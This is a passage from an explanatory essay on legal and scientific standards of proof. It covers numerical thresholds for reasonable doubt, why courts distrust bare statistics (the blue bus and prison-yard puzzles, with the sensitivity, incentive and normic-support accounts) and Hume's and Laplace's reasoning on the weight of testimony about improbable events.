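The judges' individual answers varied. Of the 171 federal judges who put a figure on proof beyond reasonable doubt, 21 chose 100 per cent, which would make it impossible to convict anyone. Nine judges in a single New York district gave figures from 76 to 95 per cent. On average, jurors required more certainty than judges did in civil cases and less in criminal ones, so the jurors' two standards were much closer together.

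Hartsough, Ginther and colleagues (2025), in *A psychometric approach to decision-making thresholds across legal and societal domains*, had people make decisions instead of asking them to put a number on how sure they must be. Each of 5,468 participants read a short story with evidence of a certain strength, such as an 80 per cent chance that the DNA from a crime was the suspect's, and then decided whether he did it. The researchers worked out how strong participants had to think the evidence was for half of them to decide that he did.

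This threshold was 83 per cent with the instruction on reasonable doubt, 61 per cent with the instruction on the balance of probabilities, and 55 per cent with no instruction. In stories about subjects such as medicine, science and money, the thresholds were 66, 52 and 36 per cent. Differences in the stories' wording explained some of the gap but, as a further experiment showed, not all of it. In these experiments, people were less willing to convict on weak evidence than to accept a medical or scientific claim on it, which counts against the idea that they are generally more willing.

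The participants did not follow the formula closely, though. When Hartsough and colleagues told them how much the person in the story would lose from a decision, even a tenfold increase in the loss hardly changed the threshold. People may be cautious about calling someone a criminal, whatever the punishment. The participants were also judging imaginary suspects, and might take more care with a real one.

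Three young men robbed a woman in Washington, D.C., and about a month later she picked out photographs of suspects. She rated her certainty about two of them "seven or eight" on a scale of one to ten, and a court found one of the two guilty on her testimony alone. In 2004 an appeal court reversed the finding by two votes to one, partly because Simon and Mahan's survey suggested that very few judges would accept 80 per cent as proof beyond reasonable doubt. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify the standard "a search for fool's gold".

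The majority was probably right to reverse the finding, but it treated the witness's confidence as the probability of guilt. That probability also depends on how the police ran the identification and whom they had reason to suspect.

### Objections to using numbers

In 1983 a Nevada trial judge told jurors that, on a scale of zero to ten, the civil standard was a little over five and reasonable doubt was about seven and a half. The state's Supreme Court reversed. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) quotes the court's view that reasonable doubt is "inherently qualitative" and that numbers may lower the standard and confuse jurors. The judge's figure was certainly low, since a threshold of 0.75 implies that a wrongful conviction is only three times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. But this is a reason to choose a higher number and does not show that using numbers is a mistake.

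Many judges share the Nevada court's dislike of percentages. Several who wrote to McCauliff complained that percentages are mechanical or are not how judges think. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe made a more serious objection in 1971. Jurors who hear that 95 per cent is enough learn that they may convict someone despite a one in twenty chance that he is innocent. Tribe feared that this would make them readier to convict, and that they would treat their task as a calculation and forget they were judging a person. This is a reason to keep numbers out of the jury room, but scholars can still use them to work out what the standards should be.

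Keeping numbers from jurors also has a drawback, because people understand the verbal standards so differently. *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, by Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson, reviews research suggesting that even one person may take reasonable doubt to cover probabilities from about 50 to over 90 per cent. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* found that plaintiffs won less often under stricter standards, as they should, when the definitions included probabilities, but not when they were purely verbal. With the instructions that Hartsough's team used, however, participants did demand more evidence for reasonable doubt than for the balance of probabilities.

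Better wording might help, but nobody has shown which wording is best. Judges in England and Wales tell jurors that they must be "sure", while US federal courts often say "firmly convinced". *Effects of Judicial Instructions and Juror Characteristics* (Mueller-Johnson, Dhami and Lundrigan, 2017) found that people's interpretations of the standard varied less with "sure" than with no definition, although an earlier experiment by the same researchers had found the opposite. In *Beyond a reasonable doubt* (2026), 220 lay people reported understanding the two definitions about equally well.

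The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo doubt that jurors compare a probability with a threshold. On their account, jurors compare the prosecution's explanation of the evidence with the defence's and ask whether one is sufficiently more plausible. Lazic (2026), in *Relative plausibility versus probabilism*, argues that this is compatible with using probabilities, because Allen and Pardo describe the jury's task, while probability theory provides a method for carrying it out consistently. If jurors meet a few conditions, such as not counting evidence twice and reaching the same result whatever order they consider it in, the relative plausibility of two explanations equals their posterior odds, which are the ratio of their probabilities given the evidence.

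This works for comparing two explanations, but it doesn't by itself give the probability of guilt. Suppose the prosecution's story has a probability of 0.5 and the defence's has a probability of 0.05, and the remaining 0.45 is the probability that someone else did it in a way nobody described in court. The prosecution's story is ten times as probable as the defence's, yet the accused is as likely to be innocent as guilty. Lazic wants the defence to offer a definite alternative, but an innocent person may not know what happened. He also suggests that prior odds of 1 to 1 are often appropriate. In the original case against Gray, with ten key-holders and a likelihood ratio of 20, this would raise the probability of guilt from 69 to 95 per cent without any new evidence.

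### When the evidence does not settle the question

A court cannot leave a question open, because doing nothing would also favour one side. If a judge never decided whether Gray owed the company for the car, Gray would keep the money. If a criminal court never reached a verdict, he would remain under accusation, perhaps in jail. The burden of proof therefore settles in advance who loses if the evidence falls short. In a criminal trial this is the prosecution, and in a civil case it is usually the person making the claim. It can also be the other side, as in the overtime case, where the employer had to prove that the exemption applied and would lose if the evidence was evenly balanced.

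Jurors do not always understand that the prosecution bears the burden of proof. *Instructing Jurors on Reasonable Doubt* describes a study of real jurors in Wyoming, nearly a third of whom thought that once the state had produced some evidence, the defendant had to persuade them of his innocence. Some instructions may encourage this mistake. *The effect of jury instructions on verdict thresholds and guilt perception* tested Colorado's new instruction, which mentions a "real possibility" that the defendant is not guilty, in an experiment with 896 Americans. More than a third thought these words put some burden on the defence. In *Refocusing the Burden of Proof in Criminal Cases*, Solan similarly complains that asking jurors to look for a reasonable doubt draws their attention to whether the defendant can supply another explanation. He thinks a standard of clear and convincing evidence may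 be harder for prosecutors to meet.

Bohlander imagines a driver who causes a crash and says that a UFO distracted him. Suppose the law accepts this as an excuse, and the court thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that he is telling the truth. If the prosecution has to disprove the excuse beyond reasonable doubt, the court must acquit him. If the other driver sues him and he has to prove the excuse on the balance of probabilities, he loses and may have to pay an enormous sum. The two results are consistent because the standards of proof differ, and neither court has decided whether there was a UFO.

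A scientist usually also has the option of waiting. In the case where the probability of Gray's guilt is 0.93, let a wrongful acquittal count as a loss of 1 unit and a wrongful conviction as a loss of 10. The expected loss is then about 0.74 for convicting and about 0.93 for acquitting. If a camera recording will settle the matter next week, and a week's delay adds a loss of only 0.1, waiting is better than either verdict, even though the evidence already passes the threshold for conviction. A court can sometimes adjourn for a week, but it cannot keep Gray waiting for twenty years. Researchers can often wait that long for better data, so they may reasonably decline to accept a claim that a court in the same position would have to act on.

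Being able to wait does not justify rejecting the claim, however. A scientist who says "not proved yet" should be willing to look at new evidence and have some idea of what that evidence might be. Waiting also becomes less reasonable as delay does more harm. Health officials in an epidemic may have to act on reports they would never put in a textbook.

### Asylum and disability claims

People who flee persecution often leave without documents, and the government they fear is unlikely to help them prove their case. US asylum law therefore allows an applicant to meet her burden of proof with testimony alone, if the judge finds it credible, persuasive and sufficiently specific. The judge may ask for corroboration even of credible testimony, but must excuse its absence if the applicant does not have it and cannot reasonably get it.

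She also does not have to show that persecution is more likely than not. In 1987 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a fear of persecution could be well founded even if the chance was only 10 per cent. This figure concerns the danger she would face, and a judge still has to decide whether to believe her account of the past. The low figure makes sense because a judge who wrongly refuses her may expose her to torture or death. Wrongly accepting her does the public much less harm, though the harm grows if many people make false claims. If a wrongful refusal is nine times as bad as a wrongful acceptance, the formula gives a threshold of 0.1.

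US disability benefits depend less on the claimant's word. By law, her statements about pain cannot establish disability without medical signs or laboratory findings of a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause the pain. Once she has shown this, officials must consider what she says about how bad the pain is and how much it limits her, and they may not reject her account solely because the medical evidence does not confirm it.

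Wrongly refusing a disability claim can leave a disabled person without an income, while wrongly granting one may cost the public money for many years. The requirement for medical support is easiest to defend when a doctor can examine a joint or order a scan, because better evidence is then available at a modest cost. It is harder on people with disorders that few tests can detect, who may be in as much pain as someone with a visible injury but have much more difficulty proving it. Asylum law excuses applicants who cannot reasonably obtain corroboration, but disability law has no equivalent exception to its basic medical requirement.

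### University hearings and newsrooms

University hearings about sexual misconduct often have no witnesses except the two students involved. Federal rules from 2020, which came back into force in 2025 after a court struck down their replacement, let American universities decide these cases on either the balance of probabilities or clear and convincing evidence. The rules also require universities to presume that the accused student is not responsible until the process ends, and to hold a live hearing at which each side's adviser can question the other side.

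The choice of standard depends mainly on how one weighs the two possible mistakes. A student wrongly found responsible may lose his degree and his reputation. A wrong finding in his favour may leave the complainant sharing a campus with someone who attacked her, or drive her out of the university. People who think these harms are about equal should prefer the balance of probabilities, and people who think wrongful expulsion is worse should prefer the higher standard. Neither standard makes up for a poor investigation. A university cannot force outside witnesses to attend, but it can often obtain messages, door records and accounts from friends who saw the students that night.

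Newsrooms set their own rules. The Associated Press, a news agency, normally requires more than one source when sources are anonymous, and it expects its reporters to hold a story while they look for confirmation. In rare cases it accepts a single authoritative source whose information is so detailed that its accuracy is not in doubt. As with corroboration in court, a second source adds little if both heard the story from the same person.

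An editor can usually wait a day, at the risk that a competitor will publish first. Much of the harm from a false story falls on the person it is about, particularly in the United States, where a public official who sues a newspaper must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it knowingly or recklessly published a falsehood. This high standard is meant to protect public debate, but it leaves some people without compensation for false reports. A newspaper that considered only its own legal risk would therefore publish too readily, and its sourcing rules partly correct for this.

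### Acting on a friend's warning

People act on much weaker testimony in daily life, and are often right to do so. Suppose a cook has picked mushrooms for dinner and a friend says they look poisonous. Throwing away good mushrooms wastes one meal, but eating poisonous ones could be fatal. If the second mistake is 10,000 times as bad as the first, it makes sense to throw the mushrooms away when the chance that they are poisonous is above about 0.01 per cent, so the warning is worth heeding even if the friend knows little about mushrooms. The cook can throw them away without believing that they are poisonous, or keep them in a jar if an expert can check them tomorrow.

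The same friend might say that a colleague steals from people's desks. That is reason enough to lock a drawer, which takes little effort and harms nobody if the friend is wrong. It would be a poor reason to have the colleague dismissed, because a mistake would hurt her most, and an employer could first check the stock records or ask her for an explanation. Similarly, when a pilot reports a strange object ahead, an air traffic controller should warn nearby aircraft immediately, but an astronomer who wants to know what it was can wait for the radar data.

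## Why courts prefer a witness to a statistic

A civil court will often decide a case on the word of one fallible witness but hesitate to decide it on a statistic alone, even if the statistic makes the same claim just as probable. Courts therefore seem to treat a standard of proof as more than a level of probability. Outside court, people usually trust the statistic more. Critics who think courts trust witnesses too much could also argue that courts trust statistics too little.

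### The rodeo, the bus and the prison yard

In *The Probable and the Provable*, the philosopher Cohen (1977) imagines a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say whether a particular spectator paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that he did not pay is 0.501, so on the balance of probabilities the organisers should win the price of admission from him. They could then win the same case against everyone else and collect 1,000 admissions, although 499 people had already paid.

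Laurence Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) describes a plaintiff negligently run down by a blue bus. The plaintiff can prove that the defendant operates four-fifths of the blue buses in town, but not that this was one of them. Later writers usually call the companies Blue Bus and Red Bus and suppose that nobody saw the colour. Tribe based the example on a 1945 Massachusetts case, *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, in which nobody offered statistics. The injured woman showed only that the defendant had the sole licence to run a bus line on that street. The court said the mathematical chances perhaps "somewhat favor" her claim, but that this was not enough.

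The third case is a murder imagined by the legal scholar Charles Nesson, which Shaviro (1989) describes in *Statistical-Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*. Twenty-four of the 25 prisoners in an enclosed yard kill a guard while the other hides in a shed, and nobody can tell which prisoner hid. Each has a 96 per cent chance of being guilty, which is higher than the figure most judges give for proof beyond reasonable doubt, but few people would convict any of them. In *Reasonable Doubt and Permissive Inferences*, Nesson (1979) argues that reasonable doubt is inconsistent with an "unassisted leap from aggregate likelihood" to guilt in a specific case.

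These cases are puzzling because courts accept witnesses who are no more reliable than the statistics they reject. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two versions of the bus accident. In one, Blue Bus owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area and nobody saw whose bus it was. In the other, an eyewitness says that the bus belonged to Blue Bus, and she is right about 70 per cent of the time when she says this. A court would readily find against the company on her word, but probably not on the statistic, even though it would be wrong equally often.

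In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, the statistic gives the prior odds and the witness's testimony gives a likelihood ratio. If Blue Bus runs 80 per cent of the buses, the odds that it was responsible are 4 to 1. If the two companies run the same number of buses, the prior odds are 1 to 1. But a witness who names the right company 80 per cent of the time has a likelihood ratio of 4, so her testimony also brings the odds to 4 to 1.

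A court that has a witness would still be unwise to ignore the statistic. Suppose Blue Bus runs 80 per cent of the buses and Red Bus runs the rest, and a witness who identifies the colour correctly 80 per cent of the time says that the bus was red. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, leaving a 50 per cent chance that Red Bus was responsible. Jurors who heard only the witness might put that chance at 80 per cent and find against the wrong company in half of such cases. The puzzle is therefore whether a statistic is enough on its own, and a court could refuse to decide a case on a statistic alone while still giving it weight.

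### How people and courts treat bare statistics

Ordinary people share the courts' reluctance. The psychologist Gary Wells showed this in 1992 with versions of the bus case. *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) explains that Wells compared evidence of an 80 per cent chance that the defendant was responsible with evidence that identified the defendant as responsible and was 80 per cent reliable. Mock jurors thought the defendant about equally likely to be responsible in both cases but were less willing to find against the defendant in the first. Psychologists call this the Wells effect, and later experiments have reproduced it.

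In one of Wells's versions, tyre tracks matched 80 per cent of one company's buses and 20 per cent of the other's, and people were still reluctant to find the first company liable. They were much more willing when an expert, using a method that was right 80 per cent of the time, concluded from the tracks that the bus belonged to that company. Wells suggested that people want evidence that would have to be wrong if the defendant were not responsible. If the bus belonged to the other company, the expert was wrong, but the figures on how many buses have matching tyres could still be right.

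Niedermeier and colleagues found more support for another explanation, that people are reluctant to find a defendant liable when they can easily imagine how the defendant might not be responsible. It is a little easier to imagine one of the other company's buses on the road than to imagine how a competent expert went wrong.

Participants in the 2025 experiments by Hartsough's team accepted a percentage as proof of guilt if it was high enough, so the reluctance to rely on statistics in court is not a dislike of percentages as such. Most people also accept statistics as a basis for belief. In two lottery-ticket studies that Ebert and colleagues (2018) describe, about 90 per cent of participants said that nobody can know from the odds alone that a ticket has lost, but about 80 per cent said that a person could justifiably believe it.

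Courts may be less hostile to statistics than philosophers suppose. Smiciklas, of Northwestern University's law school, argues that US law has no general aversion to them, and that even a bare statistic can support a verdict if it is reliable and otherwise admissible. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman had developed cancer from a drug that several companies had sold years earlier, but she could not show which company had made the pills. The Supreme Court of California allowed her to recover damages from the companies in proportion to their market shares.

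This solution would make each rodeo spectator pay 0.501 of the admission price. The organisers would collect the price of 501 admissions, which is what they were owed, but the 499 spectators who had already paid would each pay about half as much again as they should. The solution works only for money, because a court cannot convict each of the 25 prisoners of 96 per cent of a murder.

A judge may also distrust a bare statistic because the person offering it should have found better evidence. The injured pedestrian could have asked for the companies' timetables or had their buses checked for damage. Tribe reads *Smith* as requiring evidence about the particular bus unless she can explain why she has none. This is a good reason to suspect a lazy or evasive claimant, but it does not explain why a court would distrust the statistic in the prison yard case, where there is no more evidence to find.

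### A causal link

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, thinks that people want evidence with the right causal connection to what happened. In her example, Mrs Smith crashes late at night while avoiding a cab that is weaving across the road. Red Cab runs six out of ten cabs in town, and Green Cab runs the rest. If a witness says the cab looked red, its being red would explain why it looked red to him. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that evening that turned into a drunken brawl, the party would explain why one of them caused the crash. But the number of red cabs in town neither caused this cab to be red nor resulted from its being red.

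Thomson accepts some statistical evidence. Suppose a man says an employer rejected him because of his race, and shows that the racial mix of its workforce differs greatly from that of the local population. A policy of discrimination would explain both the difference and his rejection, so the statistic has the right connection to his claim.

She also explains why the connection might matter. Alfred knows that Bert holds five of the hundred tickets in a lottery. He tells Bert, "I know you are going to lose", and says that Bert may as well throw the tickets away. If Bert discovers that Alfred was relying only on the 95 per cent chance of his losing, he has a right to complain even if he does lose, because Alfred implied that he had something more, such as inside information. Thomson thinks that jurors who declare someone guilty also need more than favourable odds, because otherwise it is just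 luck if they are right.

The tyre tracks are a problem for this account. A bus leaves tracks because of the tyres it has, so the tracks have the kind of causal connection that Thomson describes, yet people resisted them almost as much as they resisted market shares. A causal connection can also be very weak. Courts would not find against Red Cab merely because its drivers had been to a party. And an innocent defendant has little reason to care whether a mistaken verdict came from a weak causal clue or a strong statistic.

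### Sensitivity

Enoch and colleagues propose testing whether a belief is sensitive, meaning that the person would probably not have held it had it been false. Suppose you buy a lottery ticket with a one in a million chance of winning, and believe after the draw that it has lost. You would believe this even if it had won, because the odds would be the same. But if you read the winning numbers in a newspaper and yours are not among them, your belief is sensitive, since the newspaper would probably have printed your numbers if you had won. Most people would say you know the ticket lost if you read the results, but not if you rely only on the odds, even if the chance of a misprint makes the two beliefs equally probable.

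The bus case works the same way. If the bus had belonged to Red Bus, the eyewitness would probably not have said it belonged to Blue Bus, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70 per cent of the buses. Similarly, the evidence against the prisoner in the shed would have been the same whether or not he joined the others, because he would have been in the yard with them either way.

Some legal scholars make a similar point with likelihood ratios. They say that a bare statistic has a ratio of 1, and so no weight, because the prosecution could use it against the defendant whatever he did. But the ratio depends on which group of people the court starts with. Suppose the prison holds 1,000 people, of whom 24 are guilty. All 24 were in the yard, but only one of the 976 innocent prisoners was, so being there has a likelihood ratio of 976. This raises the odds of guilt from 24:976 to 24:1, a probability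 of 96 per cent. A court that starts with only the 25 people in the yard gets the same answer, but being in the yard now has a ratio of 1. Sensitivity therefore concerns more than whether the statistic has weight.

A belief can be well supported without being sensitive. Suppose a witness clearly sees a robber she has known for years. Unknown to anyone but the brothers, the robber's identical twin is waiting round the corner in the same clothes, ready to take over if the robber loses his nerve. If the robber had not done it, the witness would have seen the twin and still accused the robber, and the court would still have believed him guilty. The court's belief is therefore not sensitive, but the twin took no part in the robbery, and the court does nothing wrong by relying on her evidence. Enoch and colleagues can accept such examples, since they claim only that sensitivity is usually a good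 thing for a belief to have.

Enoch and colleagues themselves raise the harder objection that it is unclear why courts should care about knowledge. Suppose you must choose the legal system your children will live under. One convicts only on knowledge of guilt, while the other convicts on less respectable grounds but convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the second, and call choosing the first a kind of fetishism. They seem right, because a man imprisoned for a murder he did not commit gains nothing from the court having had more respectable grounds for its mistake.

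### Incentives

Enoch and colleagues defend the courts' reluctance to rely on statistics by looking at what verdicts encourage people to do. Suppose a prisoner in a yard is deciding whether to join an attack on a guard, and the penalty is ten years. If the court convicts everyone who was in the yard, he gets ten years whether he attacks or hides. If it instead relies on a witness who is right about each prisoner 80 per cent of the time, his expected penalty is eight years if he attacks and two if he hides. The six-year difference gives him more reason to stay out of the attack.

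Deciding cases by statistics alone would also give bus companies bad incentives. Suppose nobody can identify the bus in 100 accidents a year, of which Blue Bus causes 80 and Red Bus causes 20. If courts always find against Blue Bus because it is the larger company, it pays for all 100, and Red Bus has less financial reason to maintain its brakes.

This argument explains why courts should sometimes give up a little accuracy, because a rule that judges past crimes accurately may lead to more crimes in future. Like the sensitivity argument, it relies on the fact that the statistic would have been the same whatever the defendant had done. But it fits the law better, because preventing harm is one of the law's main purposes, whereas producing knowledge for its own sake is not.

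Still, the incentive account does not explain all of the reluctance. Suppose the prison is about to close and the court will keep its verdicts secret, so that no future prisoner could learn from them. Most people would still think it wrong to convict all 25. Courts also consider evidence that stays the same whatever the defendant does. Gray's key to the yard is evidence against him, although he had it whether or not he took the car. Defenders of the account can reply that the key only adds weight to other evidence, and that nobody would convict him on the key alone.

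### Normic support and DNA matches

The philosopher Martin Smith asks instead what would need explaining if the evidence turned out to be misleading. If a good eyewitness said that the bus belonged to Blue Bus and it did not, there would have to be some explanation. Perhaps the light was bad, or she was lying. If 90 per cent of the buses belonged to Blue Bus and this one did not, nothing would need explaining. In the second case, according to an article on Oxford University Press's blog, "you took a gamble and you lost". Smith says that evidence gives a claim normic support if there would have to be an explanation for the claim being false despite the evidence. In his view, a belief needs this support to be justified, however probable it is.

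DNA matches are the strongest objection. When police have a trace from a crime but no suspect, they may search a database of DNA profiles and find a match, which lawyers call a cold hit. The match may be almost the only evidence, and its strength depends on a statistic about how many people share the profile. If an innocent person shares it, this is a rare coincidence, but like a lottery win it needs no special explanation. For this reason, Smith groups cold hits with bare statistics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Yet some American appeal courts have held that a cold hit can be enough for a conviction. A Missouri court allowed this where the chance that somebody else was the source was one in a quintillion (a billion billion) and casual contact could not explain the DNA.

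Enoch and colleagues treat DNA differently because a match is sensitive. If somebody else had left the blood, its profile would almost certainly have been different, and the search would not have led to this man. But a match can be sensitive without making guilt very probable. Suppose one person in 100 million has the profile, and 50 million people could have committed the crime. The prior odds are about 1 to 50 million and the likelihood ratio is 100 million, so the posterior odds that the matching man left the blood are only 2 to 1, a probability of about 67 per cent. If the profile's frequency were one in a quintillion, a coincidence would be so unlikely that a laboratory mistake would be the more serious worry. Courts have good reason to treat these two matches differently, but normic support does not provide it, because a coincidence would need equally little explanation in both cases.

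Smith's account also fits poorly with the lottery studies, in which most people thought the odds could justify a belief but not give knowledge. Smith could reply that most people are wrong, or that they are using "justified" loosely. Enoch and colleagues also point out that nobody has a good theory of which mistakes call for an explanation, so the account may replace one unexplained distinction with another.

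### Relevant alternatives

The philosopher Georgi Gardiner thinks that jurors must rule out only the relevant alternatives, which are the possibilities that a reasonable person would take seriously in the circumstances. A stricter standard of proof requires them to rule out more possibilities. When an eyewitness says that the bus was blue, her testimony counts against the possibility that it was red. Jurors may ignore the possibility that someone repainted a red bus that morning, unless they have reason to suspect it. If their only evidence is the blue bus company's market share, the possibility that the bus was red remains relevant.

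Sarah Moss, another philosopher, has a related account in which jurors must know, not just think, that Blue Bus is probably responsible before a civil court can find against it. Moss thinks that jurors lack this knowledge if they cannot rule out that the defendant is an exception to the statistic. In the prison yard case, every juror knows that one prisoner is innocent and has no evidence that it is not the defendant.

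Trials work much like this. The defence lawyer suggests a possibility, for example that the porter has a grudge against Gray, and the prosecutor tries to rule it out. The account also explains why a single witness may not be enough. False accusations are common in known wrongful convictions, so the possibility that a sole accuser is lying is often relevant, and her word alone does not rule it out.

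The difficulty for this account is deciding which alternatives are relevant. Another person could always share the defendant's DNA profile. If jurors may ignore this possibility because it is very improbable, then relevance depends partly on probability, and at some point a bare statistic should also be strong enough to convict. If probability has nothing to do with relevance, even a DNA match with a one-in-a-quintillion chance of coincidence would not be enough. The account faces some trouble whether or not it allows jurors to convict a prisoner in the absurd case of a yard with a billion attackers and one innocent man.

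Bolinger, in *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence*, suggests that relying on statistics about a group puts more innocent people at risk than relying on a witness. Suppose 80 per cent of a group are guilty, and Alex belongs to it. If people may treat Alex as guilty for that reason, they may treat every innocent member the same way, and do so again the next time somebody commits a crime. A mistaken witness usually harms only the person she names. Under the formula that derives a standard of proof from the harm errors cause, this extra harm would raise the threshold for statistics about groups of people. The argument is strong against convicting young men because young men commit most burglaries, but much weaker in the case of a bus company.

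### The view that the preference is a mistake

Shaviro rejects the whole search for a justification, including the common argument that convicting on statistics makes it certain that an innocent person will suffer. If the court convicts all 25 prisoners, exactly one of them is innocent. If it convicts 25 people in unrelated trials, each on the word of a witness who makes guilt 96 per cent probable, then on average one of them is innocent too. The only difference is that in the prisoners' case everyone knows in advance that an innocent person will be convicted. Shaviro concludes that the preference for witnesses reflects "squeamishness rather than coherent morality", because people mind the risk of a wrongful conviction less than they mind being told about it.

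*Statistical Evidence* (2022) also argues that statistics alone should be enough for a criminal conviction or a civil ruling. Defenders of this position can point to evidence that eyewitnesses are often wrong and that jurors overrate witnesses who had a poor view. Courts that used more statistics would probably make fewer mistakes.

Part of the answer is that real statistics are less tidy than the ones in the puzzles. Blue Bus may run 80 per cent of the buses in town but only 30 per cent on the street where the accident happened, or none there after ten at night. Lawyers can challenge such a figure, just as they can ask a witness about the light. If the statistic and the testimony still make the claim equally probable after those challenges, Shaviro's argument is hard to answer on grounds of accuracy alone. The best remaining defence seems to be the incentive argument, which gives courts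 a reason to prefer the witness even though her evidence is no better a guide to what happened.

Others have also come to doubt that a theory of knowledge or justified belief can explain the preference by itself. Fratantonio takes this view in *Evidence, Risk, and Proof Paradoxes* after examining what standards of proof are for. The philosopher Lewis Ross thinks criminal proof has a different basis from civil proof and must be interpreted especially strictly. If he is right, a court could consistently make Blue Bus pay on the basis of a statistic and still refuse to convict a prisoner on a stronger one.

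### What the explanations imply outside court

The incentive argument applies only where people decide how to behave in light of a verdict. When astronomers or forecasters rely on statistics, they do not change how easily a planet is mistaken for an aircraft or where a storm goes. Predictions about people can also be used without punishing anyone. Bishop and Trout's *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules* defends simple formulas that combine a few measured facts, and such formulas often predict as well as experts or better. An insurer that used one to set Blue Bus's premium would not be accusing the company of causing any particular accident.

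A statistic that is insensitive to one event can be highly sensitive to a pattern. The number of blue buses would be the same whoever hit the pedestrian, but a count of buses would have come out differently if Red Bus had run most of them. Likewise, if a drug did not cause rashes, a careful comparison of patients who took it with patients who did not would probably show no difference in how often they had rashes. A single patient, however, might have had a rash anyway and blamed the drug. A researcher who prefers the comparison to the patient's story can therefore be applying the same test as a court that prefers the eyewitness to the market share. They prefer different kinds of evidence because the court's claim is about one event and the researcher's is about a pattern. Thomson's account gives much the same result, since a causal effect of the drug would explain the difference between the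 two groups.

Requiring normic support would limit what people may believe outright, but they could still act on statistics. Someone with a lottery ticket can sensibly refuse to spend the prize before the draw without believing that the ticket will lose. Enoch and colleagues think it rational to avoid sandwiches from a deli with a bad record, and doing so doesn't require believing that today's sandwich is off. On the relevant-alternatives account, an investigator should use statistics about earlier cases to decide which explanations to check in the current case, and then check them.

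Suppose nine in ten reports of a strange light in the sky turn out to be aircraft, planets or satellites. A busy astronomer may reasonably decide on that basis not to drive out and look. But the figure would be the same whether this caller had seen Venus or something nobody has yet explained, so an astronomer who wants to say what the caller saw still has to find out where Venus was at the time.

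## How the improbability of a claim affects the weight of testimony

An astronomer who has ruled out Venus as the source of a caller's sighting must still decide how far to believe the caller, who describes something nobody has reliably seen before. Hume thought that testimony loses force in proportion to how unusual the reported event is. He quotes a saying that Romans used even during the lifetime of Cato, a statesman they greatly respected: "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato."

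Miracles are the extreme case of an improbable claim. Hume defines a miracle as a violation of a law of nature, and he thinks people recognise such laws only where all their experience agrees. His maxim is that no testimony can establish a miracle unless its falsehood would be "more miraculous" than the event itself. If someone tells him that a dead man came back to life, he asks which is more likely, that this happened or that the speaker is lying or mistaken, and rejects the less likely explanation.

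Richard Price, a Welsh minister and philosopher, replied in 1767 that "improbabilities as such do not lessen the capacity of testimony to report truth". In his view, testimony is false only when the witness intends to deceive or is mistaken. On this view, if a witness is right ten times for every time she is wrong, the odds are ten to one in favour of whatever she reports, even if they were a million to one against it before she spoke. This seems right for a lottery. A particular ticket has a tiny chance of winning, yet people sensibly believe a newspaper that prints the winning number. Hume's maxim seems to imply that they shouldn't, because misprints are much more common than wins for that ticket.

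### Two draws from a million balls

Suppose somebody draws a ball at random from a box of balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000. A witness who is right 99 per cent of the time says it is number 483,216. When she is wrong, she is equally likely to name any of the other numbers.

Suppose one ball is drawn from a million numbered balls, and a witness who is right 99 per cent of the time says it was number 483,216. The prior odds on that number are 1 to 999,999. If that ball was drawn, she would name it with probability 0.99. If another ball was drawn, she would name 483,216 only if she made a mistake and happened to pick it from the 999,999 wrong numbers, a probability of about 1 in 100 million. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 99 million, and the posterior odds are 99 to 1, so her report is 99 per cent likely to be true. The number of balls doesn't affect this result, because with ten million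 balls, number 483,216 would be ten times less likely to be drawn, but she would also be ten times less likely to name it by mistake.

Now suppose the box holds one white ball and 999,999 black ones, and the same witness says the ball is white. She is still right 99 per cent of the time, but every mistake about a black ball now leads to the same false report, that it is white. The likelihood ratio is only 0.99 divided by 0.01, or 99, so the posterior odds that her report is true are 99 to 999,999, or about 1 chance in 10,000. In a million draws, she would see the white ball about once and call a black ball white about 10,000 times.

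In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered a witness who is right nine times in ten. If she reports the number of a ball drawn from 1,000 numbered balls, the probability that she is right is 9/10. If one ball in 1,000 is white and the rest are black, the probability that her report of a white ball is true is 9/1008, or just under 1 per cent. Laplace explained the difference by the number of false reports available to her. A witness lying about a numbered ball has 999 false numbers to choose from, so she is unlikely to pick any particular one, but a witness lying about a black ball can only call it white.

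Price was therefore right about the lottery, and Hume would have been right about the white ball. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, traces their disagreement to a shared assumption that a given kind of testimony is equally strong whatever it reports. He repairs Hume's maxim by arguing that testimony can make an improbable event more likely than not only if the event is more probable than a false report of that particular event would be if it had not happened. The numbered ball passes this test because its chance of coming out is one in a million and the chance of a false report of it is one in 100 million. The white ball fails because the chance of a false report is one in 100.

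Laplace also saw that a lottery report can become as weak as a report of the white ball. Suppose the witness has bet on 483,216 and names it whenever she gives a wrong answer. The likelihood ratio then drops from 99 million to 99. Even if she names it in only a tenth of her wrong answers, her report of it has about 1 chance in 1,000 of being true. Her overall accuracy is still 99 per cent, so a listener who knew only that figure would not notice the problem.

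### Which draw a miracle resembles

The philosopher of science John Earman thinks, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), that a miracle could resemble either draw, depending on the details. In practice, the weight of the testimony depends on how often people report such things falsely. An essay published by Internet Infidels points out that people typically report lottery wins only when somebody has won, but people, including some who are otherwise credible, often report miracles that did not happen.

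In the second half of his essay, Hume gives reasons to expect false reports of miracles in particular. People enjoy surprise and wonder, and even those who do not believe a marvellous story like to astonish others with it. A religious believer may imagine things, or may knowingly tell a false story for the sake of a holy cause. These tendencies lower the likelihood ratio, whereas the improbability of a miracle alone does not. Millican considers this part of the essay stronger than the maxim. Earman objects that Hume did little to find out how often particular witnesses had been wrong. Religious enthusiasts as a group may often make mistakes, but a group of believers determined to keep false miracles out of the record might make very few.

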